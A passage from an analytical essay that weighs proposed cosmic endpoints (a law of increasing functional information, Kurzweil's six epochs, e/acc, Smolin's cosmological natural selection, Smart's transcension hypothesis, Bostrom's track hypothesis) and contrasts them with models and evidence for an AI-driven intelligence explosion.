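Part of this is close to true by definition. If selection favours arrangements that do a job better, fewer possible arrangements will do it as well as the ones selected, and functional information measures how rare those arrangements are. The law leaves open the more interesting question of how widely and for how long selection operates. Wong and colleagues note that evolution can slow down or stop, as mineral evolution nearly does when a planet freezes. For a fixed set of N possible arrangements, functional information can't exceed log₂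 N bits. New ingredients can raise this ceiling, but the law doesn't guarantee that they will keep appearing.

### Replies to the proposed law

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman welcomes the law for making such questions legitimate, while the astrobiologist Sara Walker doubts that anyone could test it objectively. Hazen admits that nobody can calculate the functional information of even a single cell, but he points out that engineers can steer a spacecraft through the asteroid belt without being able to calculate its exact motions. This comparison is too generous, because engineers have approximate positions for the asteroids and find out quickly if they are wrong, whereas for a cell no one has an approximate figure that observation could correct.

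Wong's team did suggest one test. They think selection on Saturn's moon Titan may have favoured graphene, a form of carbon that can store hydrogen and so help to maintain the moon's methane. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for graphene there. But the team describes the idea as speculative, and if the probe finds none, they could conclude that selection on Titan was weak and keep the law.

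Evolutionary biologists have objected that the proposal ignores their field. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) complains that physicists, chemists and geologists are announcing new laws of evolution, apparently unaware of decades of existing theory. His case, summarised in Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), uses parasites as a counterexample because they often become simpler as they evolve. Wong's team had anticipated this kind of objection, writing that a species can lose some functions while its functional information rises for the function under selection. This protects the law only by separating functional information from what most people mean by complexity, so a tapeworm that has lost its gut may confirm the law without being much evidence that life is becoming more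 organised.

In a similar exchange in 2024, Meredith Root-Bernstein denied that evolution is driven towards complexity, and Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that their law allows simple things to remain widespread. That seems right, and it means the law doesn't predict a universe organised throughout. Miconi had already argued in *Evolution and Complexity* (2008) that the growth of complexity in evolution is best understood as a passive trend, as in a random walk that starts at the simplest possible level.

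Some biologists have still adopted the law. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, uses it to argue that life progresses towards greater integration and information processing, which goes further than the original claim.

Even if the law is correct, it gives little support to a cosmic endpoint. Kauffman and the physicist Paul Davies argue that evolution keeps creating possibilities that no one could have listed beforehand. If they are right, there may be no complete set of arrangements from which to pick a best one. Hazen and Wong extended their case in a 2026 book, *Time's Second Arrow*. According to Kirkus Reviews, they describe the increase of functional information as a universal imperative but accept that the second law is taking us towards heat death. Both trends can continue for now, but by Hazen and Wong's own account, living things persist only by using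 up free energy, the energy available to do work, so nothing could keep evolving once it had run out.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil does name a destination. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divided the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed:

1. Physics and chemistry, in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, in DNA.
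3. Brains, in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology, in the design of hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology.
6. The universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

Kurzweil dated the Singularity to 2045 and placed it at the start of the fifth epoch. The sixth epoch comes afterwards, and he called it "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the six epochs and the date, and described the last epoch as the conversion of ordinary matter into "computronium", which is arranged to compute as densely as possible.

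Kurzweil therefore links the near-term Singularity to something very like a final state of the universe. He does this through what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each stage of evolution builds tools that speed up the next. The first four of his six epochs describe the past, and the last two extend the pattern into the future.

The extension to the sixth epoch is the weakest step, because it requires a different kind of growth. Computing power on one planet can double every year or two for as long as engineers keep improving their machines. Once matter computes as densely as possible, a civilisation can add computing power only by acquiring more matter. Even if it expands at almost the speed of light, the volume it occupies grows only as the cube of time. After 100 years of expansion, that volume takes about 26 years to double, and after 1,000 years it takes about 260.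 Kurzweil recognised that the speed of light would determine how soon the universe wakes up, and he speculated about ways around it. Without a way around that limit, exponential growth has to end early in the sixth epoch. In a universe whose expansion is accelerating, most galaxies would also stay out of reach and total computation would be finite.

His evidence for acceleration includes the milestones that Modis collected. On a graph of the time between each milestone and the next, the points lie close to a straight line that heads towards zero at about the present day. But people remember recent events better than distant ones. Suppose a historian lists three important events from the last 10 years, three from the 90 years before that, three from the 900 before that, and so on. The gaps between events will shrink steadily as they approach the date of the list. A historian who did the same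 in 1500 would have found the world accelerating towards a singularity in 1500.

Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and pointing out that they all showed the same trend. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked the events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove the bias towards recent events that the lists share because people living in recent times compiled them all. Modis raises the problem of memory himself, but thinks it matters less for a handful of the most important events, especially those since the Renaissance. He may be right about the printing press, but it is harder to be sure that people a thousand years from now will rank the internet with the origin of life.

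The other common objection is that exponential growth usually turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve. The two are very hard to tell apart early on. The simplest kind of S-curve is only 1% below its initial exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and only 10% below at 10% of its ceiling, when it has little more than three doublings left. An exponential's good fit to past data is therefore poor evidence that there is no ceiling.

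Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one reaches its limits, engineers move to another, as they did when they went from mechanical switches to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A chain of S-curves can look like one long exponential. This has worked remarkably well for computing, so the limits of one kind of chip are not enough reason to predict an early end to progress. But each new S-curve requires a new discovery, and the laws of physics limit how much any technology can do. Kurzweil accepts these final limits but argues that they are very far away. That is a reasonable defence of rapid progress over the coming decades, but a forecast about the whole universe has to include the limits.

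### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and whose supporters want technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted under the name Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues that thermodynamics favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations, because such civilisations are better at finding and using free energy. It urges readers to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

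The factual part of this argument draws on the physicist Jeremy England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), which calculates the least entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself. If copies form at a rate g and fall apart at a rate δ, each copying must produce at least k ln(g/δ) of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The minimum is therefore higher for something that copies itself quickly and lasts a long time than for something slow or fragile. This does not imply that nature favours replicators that produce more entropy.

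England went further in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015). He argued that when an outside source of energy drives a group of particles, they may drift into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy, because changes that release a lot of heat are hard to reverse. But when Horowitz and England simulated random networks of chemical reactions in 2017, only some settled into unusual states of this kind. In 2021 a team that included England found that a group of small flapping robots tended to settle into movements in which they jostled one another least. England's physics may help to explain how lifelike behaviour begins, but it doesn't establish that matter in general tends to use as much energy as possible, and it contains no prediction about civilisations.

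Even if the tendency were real, it would not create a duty to further it. Entropy rises when a house burns down, but that is no reason to help the fire spread. Our help is unnecessary if the universe will produce greater civilisations whatever we do, and if the outcome depends on us, we need some reason to want it. A supporter of e/acc could offer one, such as the value of curing diseases or of having more minds in existence, but the strength of that reason would not depend on thermodynamics.

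The aims of using more energy and supporting more intelligence can also conflict. In an accelerating universe, a civilisation can only ever do a finite amount of computation, and any energy it dissipates without computing anything reduces that total. A civilisation that wanted as much thought as possible would therefore try to waste very little energy.

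## Could many universes converge on the same end state?

Universes could end up alike without converging. Suppose we could inspect a thousand very old universes and found all of them in the same highly organised state. There would be at least three possible explanations:

- An attractor: the processes inside each universe lead it to that state from almost any starting condition.
- Selection: universes reproduce, and the kind that ends this way has the most offspring.
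- An observer effect: many universes end differently, but we could only ever have come across these.

Only an attractor makes universes converge in the strict sense. Selection changes how common each kind of universe is, and an observer effect changes which kinds anyone sees, but neither moves a universe towards a particular state. Tipler's boundary condition assumes the result by stipulating that only universes with an Omega Point exist.

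Physicists know of one end state that many different universes would converge on. In 1983 Robert Wald proved that almost any expanding universe with a positive cosmological constant and evenly spread matter will settle into the same smooth exponential expansion, even if it starts out expanding much faster in one direction than in another. A universe in this state is nearly empty and has almost no organisation.

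Selection can change the mix of universes in a population without any universe changing from one kind to another. Suppose one kind of universe has 10 offspring and another has 100, and that offspring take after their parents. If we start with one universe of each kind, the third generation will contain a thousand of the first kind and a million of the second, so 99.9% will be of the more fertile kind.

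Physicists mostly use observer effects to explain the constants of nature, such as the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. Steven Weinberg argued in the 1980s that if the cosmological constant varies between universes, observers will find a small value, because a large one prevents galaxies from forming. Astronomers later found a small value. But Smolin (2012) objected in *A perspective on the landscape problem* that the argument works well only if no other constant varies. If the strength of the ripples in the early universe varies too, our small value becomes much less likely, and nobody can observe other universes to check what varies.

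In *The Observer Class Hypothesis*, Garrett (2011) took this kind of reasoning much further and proposed that observers are the most common form of information. An observer can absorb other pieces of information in any combination, and 20 pieces allow about a million combinations. Random strings of digits would still far outnumber observers, so Garrett's conclusion depends heavily on his postulate that such strings contain no real information.

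Observer effects are especially weak evidence about how universes end, because we could exist now whatever happens later. Tipler's final anthropic principle has the same problem. If we should expect to be typical of all the observers who will ever live, our early place in history counts somewhat against a future full of minds.

### Universes that have offspring

The best-known theory of selection among universes is cosmological natural selection, which the physicist Lee Smolin published in 1992. Smolin hypothesized that the matter collapsing inside a black hole "bounces" and becomes a new, expanding region of spacetime, and that the constants of nature change slightly and at random during the bounce.

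In this theory, a universe's fitness is the number of black holes it produces. After many generations, most universes should have constants close to a local peak of fitness, where almost any small change would mean fewer black holes. Smolin wanted to explain why our constants allow long-lived stars and complex chemistry without appealing to observers. Carbon and oxygen, for example, help cool the giant clouds of gas in which massive stars form, and massive stars leave black holes. Life also needs carbon and oxygen, but in Smolin's theory a universe's suitability for life is a by-product of selection for black holes.

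Smolin calls fitness peaks "attractors". They attract lineages rather than individual universes, because each universe's constants stay fixed throughout its existence. There may be many peaks, and a lineage that climbs one by small steps may never reach a higher one. A universe at a peak must produce many offspring universes, but it need not be highly organised.

Nobody has shown that either hypothesis is true. The cosmologist Stephon Alexander told Smithsonian magazine (*Earth's Organisms Developed Via Evolution*, 2026) that only a theory of quantum gravity could explain how a black hole might pass on the laws of physics, and physicists don't yet have one. But Smolin's theory does make predictions about our own universe.

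### The heaviest neutron star

When a massive star explodes, its core may survive as a neutron star, which packs more than the Sun's mass into a ball about the width of a city. Above a certain mass, the core can't support its own weight and becomes a black hole. The lower this limit is, the more black holes a universe produces, so Smolin's theory predicts a low limit.

The limit depends partly on particles called kaons. *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* (Brown, Lee and Rho, 2008) describes how kaons, if they are light enough, form in the centre of a neutron star and make its matter easier to compress, so the star collapses at a lower mass. A kaon's mass depends on the mass of the strange quark, which has little effect on star formation. Selection could therefore have lowered the strange quark's mass without reducing the number of black holes in some other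 way.

Smolin first put the upper limit for neutron stars at about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun. In *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006), he reported that all the well-measured neutron stars were between 1.3 and 1.45 solar masses. Astronomers then found one of about 1.97. By 2012 Smolin had raised the limit to 2 because newer models allowed neutron stars with kaons to be that heavy. He wrote that a confirmed mass of around 2.4 would contradict the theory. He kept the limit of 2 in *Temporal naturalism* (2013).

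Measurements have since come close to that figure or passed it. *Leveraging differentiable programming in the inverse problem of neutron stars* (2025) lists three heavy pulsars (neutron stars that send out regular pulses) with masses of 1.937 ± 0.014, 2.01 ± 0.04 and 2.08 ± 0.07. The first alone rules out a limit of 1.6, but none of the three is clearly above 2. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, give a mass of 2.35 ± 0.11 for a fourth pulsar and conclude with 3-sigma confidence that the limit is above 2.12. This mass depends partly on a model of the changing brightness of the pulsar's companion star, which leaves some uncertainty.

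So the original prediction has failed, and the revised one has probably failed too. The limit has moved between 1.6 and 2.5 solar masses, which makes it a weak test. Smolin gave the higher figure in *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997), where he wrote that a pulsar above it would refute the theory. A defender could point out that no well-measured pulsar has reached that mass.

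It's also unclear how much the limit matters. *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?* (2002) reports that a universe without kaons would have at most a tenth as many black holes. In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024), Bramante and Raj expect a much smaller difference, because black holes left by stars range up to about 100 solar masses and a change in the limit affects only the lightest.

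Bramante and Raj also reject this way of testing the theory. Kestrels had fewer grandchildren when biologists added eggs to their nests, and also when biologists removed eggs. Similarly, a change in one constant might produce more black holes now and fewer in later generations. This is a reasonable point about evolution, but it protects the theory from almost any observation of the kind Smolin had in mind.

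They propose a different test: searching for heavy dark matter particles, which detectors on Earth could find. If the particles are heavy enough, they could gather inside burnt-out stars and turn them into black holes over the next hundred trillion years. More than 75% of the ordinary matter in galaxies would then end up in black holes, compared with about 1% otherwise. Finding such particles would show that our universe is heading for a state full of black holes, but not that black holes produce new universes.

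The physicist Alexander Vilenkin raised another objection. In an empty, accelerating universe, quantum fluctuations should rarely produce black holes, but a larger cosmological constant would produce exponentially more of them. Over a long enough time, these would outnumber the black holes from stars, so our universe can't be near a peak in black hole production. Smolin answered that nobody should trust today's physics over such long times. He may be right, but any theory about the final state of the universe also relies on physics over such times.

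The theory's supporters disagree about what it predicts for the early universe. Smolin expected few early stars, because the gas did not yet contain the carbon and oxygen that help it cool. The Irish novelist Julian Gough predicted in July 2022 that giant black holes would form first and quickly build galaxies around themselves. The James Webb Space Telescope then found surprisingly early galaxies, which Gough counts as evidence for the theory, though Bramante and Raj consider them a problem for Smolin's version.

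### Civilisations that make universes

Several writers have added intelligent life to the process. As Smithsonian magazine explains, people have exploited increasingly powerful sources of energy, which might one day lead them to make artificial black holes. If each of these black holes produced a new universe, a universe with advanced civilisations could produce more universes than one without.

The mathematician Louis Crane proposed in the 1990s that universes and intelligent life might give rise to each other in alternation. He called this the "meduso-anthropic principle", after the jellyfish, which alternates between a free-swimming medusa and a fixed polyp. The cosmologist Edward Harrison argued in 1995 that intelligent beings create universes on purpose. He thought this would explain why we can understand our universe, since its makers would have had minds somewhat like ours.

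James Gardner, a lawyer and science writer, called his version the "selfish biocosm", after Richard Dawkins's selfish gene. In his view, a universe copies itself through life and intelligence. The philosopher Clément Vidal suggested a process he called cosmological artificial selection, in which civilisations might simulate many possible universes before deciding which to make, as a breeder decides which animals to mate.

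| Version | What makes new universes | What they inherit | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin | Black holes, mostly from stars | The parent's constants, slightly changed at random | Constants that produce many black holes |
| Crane | Black holes, including artificial ones | The parent's constants, slightly changed at random | Constants that produce civilisations able to make black holes |
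| Harrison | Intelligent beings, on purpose | Constants close to those of the makers' universe | Constants that allow intelligent life |
| Gardner | Highly developed life and intelligence | Laws and constants, which act as a genetic code | Laws that reliably lead to such life |
| Vidal | Civilisations that have simulated the alternatives | Constants that the makers choose | Whatever the makers want |

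For Crane's version to work, civilisations must make a substantial share of all black holes. Astronomers estimate that stars have left about 4 × 10¹⁹ of them in the observable universe. If each of a hundred billion galaxies had one civilisation that made black holes, each civilisation would need to make 400 million to match that number. This would take little matter, because Crane had in mind black holes of roughly a million tonnes, and 400 million of those would weigh no more than an asteroid about 70 kilometres across. The hard part would be squeezing each million tonnes into a space hundreds of times smaller than a proton. Bramante and Raj also mention the possibility that only black holes of about the Sun's mass can produce universes, in which case Crane's wouldn't produce any.

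The theories of Harrison, Gardner and Vidal require only some civilisations to want to make universes. If one in a thousand makes a million universes and the rest make none, the average is still a thousand per civilisation. Selection could therefore fill the multiverse with universes suited to intelligent life even if most civilisations did something else.

Selection also has little influence on how a universe ends. The immunologist Peter Medawar used similar reasoning to explain ageing. Natural selection hardly removes a harmful gene that acts late in life, because most animals have already reproduced or died by then. Likewise, what happens to a universe after it has finished reproducing doesn't affect how many descendants it has. Selection could shape the final state only if universes reproduced at the very end, or if whatever helped them reproduce also determined how they ended.

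### Smart's inward path

The futurist John Smart claims that civilisations everywhere converge. In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), he borrowed a distinction from biology between evolution, which is creative and unpredictable, and development, which reliably leads to the same result. Identical twins have different fingerprints, but both go through infancy, puberty and old age in the same order. Smart thinks two universes with the same constants would likewise differ in most details but pass through the same main stages.

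He once called the last of these stages a "developmental singularity". In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he argued that black holes, or something very like them, may be a "standard attractor for all higher intelligence". Each civilisation first creates non-biological intelligence, which he calls a technological singularity. The civilisation then moves into ever smaller and denser computers instead of spreading through space, and eventually leaves the visible universe.

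*The Transcension Hypothesis* (Nicholas, 2012) summarises Smart's evidence. The most complex things in the universe seem to have appeared in smaller and smaller places, first in galaxies, then around certain stars, on the surfaces of planets, in cities and now in computer chips. At each step, the new systems did more with less space, time, energy and matter. Smart also relies on Chaisson's measurements of the rising flow of energy per kilogram. If these trends continue, they will stop only at the density of a black hole, which is the greatest that physics allows for an object of a given size.

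One clear advantage of a small computer is that signals cross it faster. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth. A black hole with the Earth's mass would be less than two centimetres wide, so light would cover that distance in about one 700-millionth of the time. But by Lloyd's limits, compressing a computer doesn't increase the number of operations it can perform each second.

Smart thinks black holes would also attract civilisations because time passes more slowly near them. Someone hovering just outside a non-rotating black hole, 1% further from its centre than the horizon, would age about ten times more slowly than people far away. The rest of the universe would appear to speed up, so a civilisation there would experience a shorter wait for other black holes to merge with its own. Smart suggests that civilisations would meet in this way, compare what they had learned and perhaps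 produce new universes, a step he connects with Smolin's theory.

The whole process could be quick. Nicholas reports one estimate that a civilisation leaks radio signals for about 200 years, then takes another 400 to nearly reach the density of a black hole.

### What would count against transcension?

The hypothesis explains why we see no sign of other civilisations. Smart predicts that radio leakage from each civilisation should stop soon after it begins, and that planets with signs of life should be less common in an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilisations have had longer to develop and disappear. A civilisation that broadcast for thousands of years would count against the hypothesis, as would one that had rebuilt a large part of its galaxy.

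These tests are harder to apply than they sound. If a planet emits detectable signals for only 200 years out of several billion, a survey of a thousand stars will probably find none, whatever happens to civilisations later. A shortage of living planets in the inner galaxy could have another cause, such as radiation from exploding stars. Smart writes that leakage should cease "without exception", but he also allows for rare "developmental failures" that stay in ordinary space.

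If civilisations are common, transcension must be almost perfectly reliable to explain why we see no sign of them. Suppose a million civilisations have arisen in our galaxy and 99.99% of them turned inward. The other hundred could have spread across the galaxy, and we would notice even one that did. If civilisations are rare, the lack of any sign of them needs no special explanation.

The trend towards smaller things is also less clear than Smart suggests. Computer parts have shrunk, but people have built so many more of them that computing as a whole uses more space and energy than ever. Bacteria are tiny too, and they have spread over the whole planet. A civilisation that liked dense computers could still send out probes to collect more matter for them. Dense computers are also harder to cool, because halving a computer's width leaves it only a quarter of the surface to lose heat through.

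A deeper problem with the analogy is that it depends on a history of selection. An embryo develops reliably because natural selection has shaped its genes over millions of generations. A universe would have a similar reason to develop reliably only if it, too, came from a long line of ancestors, so Smart needs something like Smolin's theory to be true. Without it, he can generalise only from one universe that is still developing and one civilisation that has not yet transcended.

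In a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Smart argued that organisms become more predictable as they mature. A reader replied that adults behave alike because of culture, not development. Smart answered that even old people with few social ties settle into fixed routines. He may be right about people, but that is weak evidence about civilisations, which don't have genes for growing old. In the same essay he wrote that he believes life beyond biology is inevitable on Earthlike planets and will be more ethical than we are, but admitted that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

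### An end state for every set of values

Smart expects civilisations to reach the same end state because they all face the same physics. Under Nick Bostrom's track hypothesis, from Hanson's 1998 symposium, the end state depends on what civilisations want. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values, unless they made a serious mistake, and would have no reason to change those values. It would gradually arrange all the matter within its reach into whatever it valued most. A superintelligence that cared only about park benches would fill the universe with them, though Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a superintelligence.

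Each set of values therefore has its own attractor. For example, two civilisations, the Thinkers and the Gardeners, might each have 1,000 units of matter and energy. One unit supports one computer mind, and ten units keep one planet wild. The Thinkers want as many minds as possible, so they end up with 1,000 minds and no wild planets. The Gardeners want wild planets and need only 100 minds to look after them, so they end up with 100 minds and 90 wild planets.

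Whether the Thinkers begin with 300 minds or 700, they will convert everything else until they have 1,000. Their end state is therefore an attractor in the strict sense, but only for Thinkers. Giving each side more resources doesn't make their end states converge. With 2,000 units, the Thinkers have 2,000 minds, while the Gardeners may still need only 100 and can keep 190 planets.

Smart could reply that computing is useful for almost any purpose. Both civilisations might well begin by building many computers, to make plans and defend themselves. But the Gardeners want computers only as a means, and will turn the material into planets once they need fewer of them. The two civilisations might therefore look identical for a million years and still reach very different end states.

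Competition could change this. If the Thinkers threatened to take over the Gardeners' planets, the Gardeners might have to turn most of them into computers permanently. Competition can make civilisations more alike even if they value different things. But they can only compete if they can reach each other. In an accelerating universe, distant civilisations are permanently out of contact, and civilisations in separate universes presumably never compete at all.

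The track hypothesis has weak points too. There may be no final state if values keep changing, or if several powers share a region and keep renegotiating. The tracks could also merge if all sufficiently intelligent minds came to agree about what is valuable, as some philosophers think they would. Universes with such minds might then converge, but they would maximize information processing only if that was what everyone valued.

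## How does a cosmic endpoint differ from a forecast of an intelligence explosion?

The Thinkers and the Gardeners could both have gone through an intelligence explosion early in their history and still ended up with very different universes. The table compares a cosmic endpoint with an intelligence explosion.

| | Intelligence explosion | Cosmic endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Machines' ability to do research, especially on AI | Organisation and information processing |
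| Where | At first, in a few companies' data centres | Everywhere that life can reach, or the whole universe |
| Over what time | Months or years | Billions of years or far longer |
| By what mechanism | Better AI speeds up work on the next AI | A law of nature, the spread of life or selection among universes, depending on the version |
| Is it said to be necessary? | Usually not, because it depends on how hard further improvements are | Often, for example by Tipler |
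| What would refute it | AI does nearly all AI research for years, and progress doesn't speed up | For an infinite endpoint, a physical limit on computation; for a finite one, almost nothing we could observe soon |

### Four possible futures

A cosmic endpoint and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. In the following four futures, the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, so the endpoint is finite, with life doing as much computation as physics permits.

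- **Both:** In the 2030s, machines take over AI research and make decades of progress in two years. Their descendants want as many thoughts as possible, so they collect matter from every galaxy they can reach and use it as efficiently as physics allows.
- **Explosion only:** Machines make the same decades of progress in two years and then level off. They care only about looking after the Earth, never send out a probe, and perish when the Sun swells up.
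- **Endpoint only:** Every improvement in AI is much harder than the last, so there is no explosion. Computing power grows by only 0.1% a year, but after 100,000 years it has still grown about 10⁴³-fold. The delay hardly matters, because galaxies take billions of years to drift out of reach, and this slow civilisation eventually uses them all.
- **Neither:** AI improves slowly, people never settle beyond the solar system, and humanity eventually dies out as most species have.

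Nothing in known physics appears to rule out an intelligence explosion whose machines never spread through the universe, or a civilisation that reaches the cosmic endpoint slowly, without an explosion. Neither event therefore implies the other.

### Two years, one year, six months

In the 1998 debate on the Extropians' list, Hanson wrote that a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. The posts by Finney and colleagues include the passage and the exchange that followed.

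Yudkowsky started from the fact that human researchers were doubling the speed of computers about every two years. At that rate, he expected computers to match the human brain around 2035. If computers then take over the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the argument about speed that Ray Solomonoff made in 1985:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the computers are about a thousand times faster than at the start, and less than a day and a half is left.

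Tipler needed an infinite total of this kind because it defines his Omega Point, but a forecaster of an intelligence explosion needs only the first few terms of the series. Even if it stopped after ten doublings, computers would be a thousand times faster within four years.

Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on humanity's brainpower, computers should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without any such effect. If it depended on the number of people designing computers, hiring twice as many next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson didn't think anyone expected that. He asked whether anybody had figures. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many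 researchers as in the early 1970s.

Yudkowsky's sum changes if improvements get harder. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much work, every interval lasts two years and growth is only exponential. If each takes three times as much, the intervals get longer. Hanson's objection therefore defeats the argument only if the work gets harder at least as fast as the workers speed up.

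Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the series forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He considered the scenario pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He also claimed that, with computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. His post included no calculation that a reader could check.

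Damien Sullivan pointed out that the feedback had already begun, since engineers were using each generation of chips to design the next and probably couldn't have designed it otherwise. He saw no reason why this should produce more than exponential growth. His example shows that a feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion, but in 1998 people still did the creative work. The loop could become much stronger if machines did that too.

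### What decides between explosion and fade-out

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dispute largely to one number, the returns to research effort, or r. Its authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider an explosion in software alone, because companies can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

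Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. In their model,

dA/dt = A¹⁻ᵝ Eᵏ.

The exponent k measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much labour, so research labour E is proportional to software quality A. The ratio r is k divided by β. The percentage growth rate of A rises over time if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

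Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the best estimates of r, using historical data from three fields of AI research. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean an explosion, but the plausible range extends below 1 for two of the three fields.

Small differences in r have large effects. Software improvements now halve the computing power needed to train a given AI about every 4.5 months. With the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates (k = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take nearly nine years.

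The value of 1.40 for k is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that the speed would less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people publishing papers to measure the number of researchers, and computing power was growing rapidly in the same period. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers may therefore have come from greater computing power, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If k were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99, almost exactly on the borderline. That calculation is crude, because Ho and Whitfill's data determine both exponents together, but it shows how uncertain the estimates are. Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's initial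 training, which biases the estimates in the other direction.

Other obstacles could stop an explosion even if r is above 1. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find out what works in ever larger AIs, the supply of chips will limit progress. Tasks that AI can't do would also slow research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast, however clever the AI became.

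*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines another limit, the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI to its successor. In the equations above, improvements feed back instantly, so when r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Real improvements come in steps. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and if every generation took three months, there would be only four a year. Each step could multiply A by an enormous factor, but A would never become infinite in a finite time. It would do so only if the generation time fell towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, as they do in Yudkowsky's sum.

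Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the generation time in this way. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. This makes a mathematical singularity less likely, but it is little reassurance about an explosion. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast and progress never accelerated further, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

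The choice of measure can hide or exaggerate an explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, questions Good's argument with the example of chess programs, whose ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400-point gain multiplying the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same history looks exponential when plotted as odds. On either measure, the chess example is weak evidence for or against Good's argument, because chess programs don't design better chess programs.

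### AI at work on AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how much AI research AI now does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the second estimate, which is a reason to treat it with some caution.

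These shares measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up the research. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Spending on AI is also a poor measure of speed, because it is an input to the research rather than a result. For example, the cost of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but this doesn't show how much faster the research is going.

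Controlled comparisons measure ability better. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave seven AI research problems to 61 human experts and several AI agents. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours for each problem, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, because people made better use of the extra time. Wijk's team tested models from 2024, and the best systems can now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days.

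Chris Lu and colleagues tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project, with a system that chose a question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper without human help. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and reviewers scored one high enough to be accepted. This was a proof of concept, but workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, so it doesn't yet show that AI can do frontier research.

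AI still has some surprising weaknesses. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains are still below the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

If AI matched expert researchers, there could suddenly be a great many of them. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In the METR tests, an AI used about 500,000 tokens on a problem that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing these figures gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer. They assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current ones. So many researchers might also get in each other's way, which r has to account for, among other things.

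### A forecast that moved

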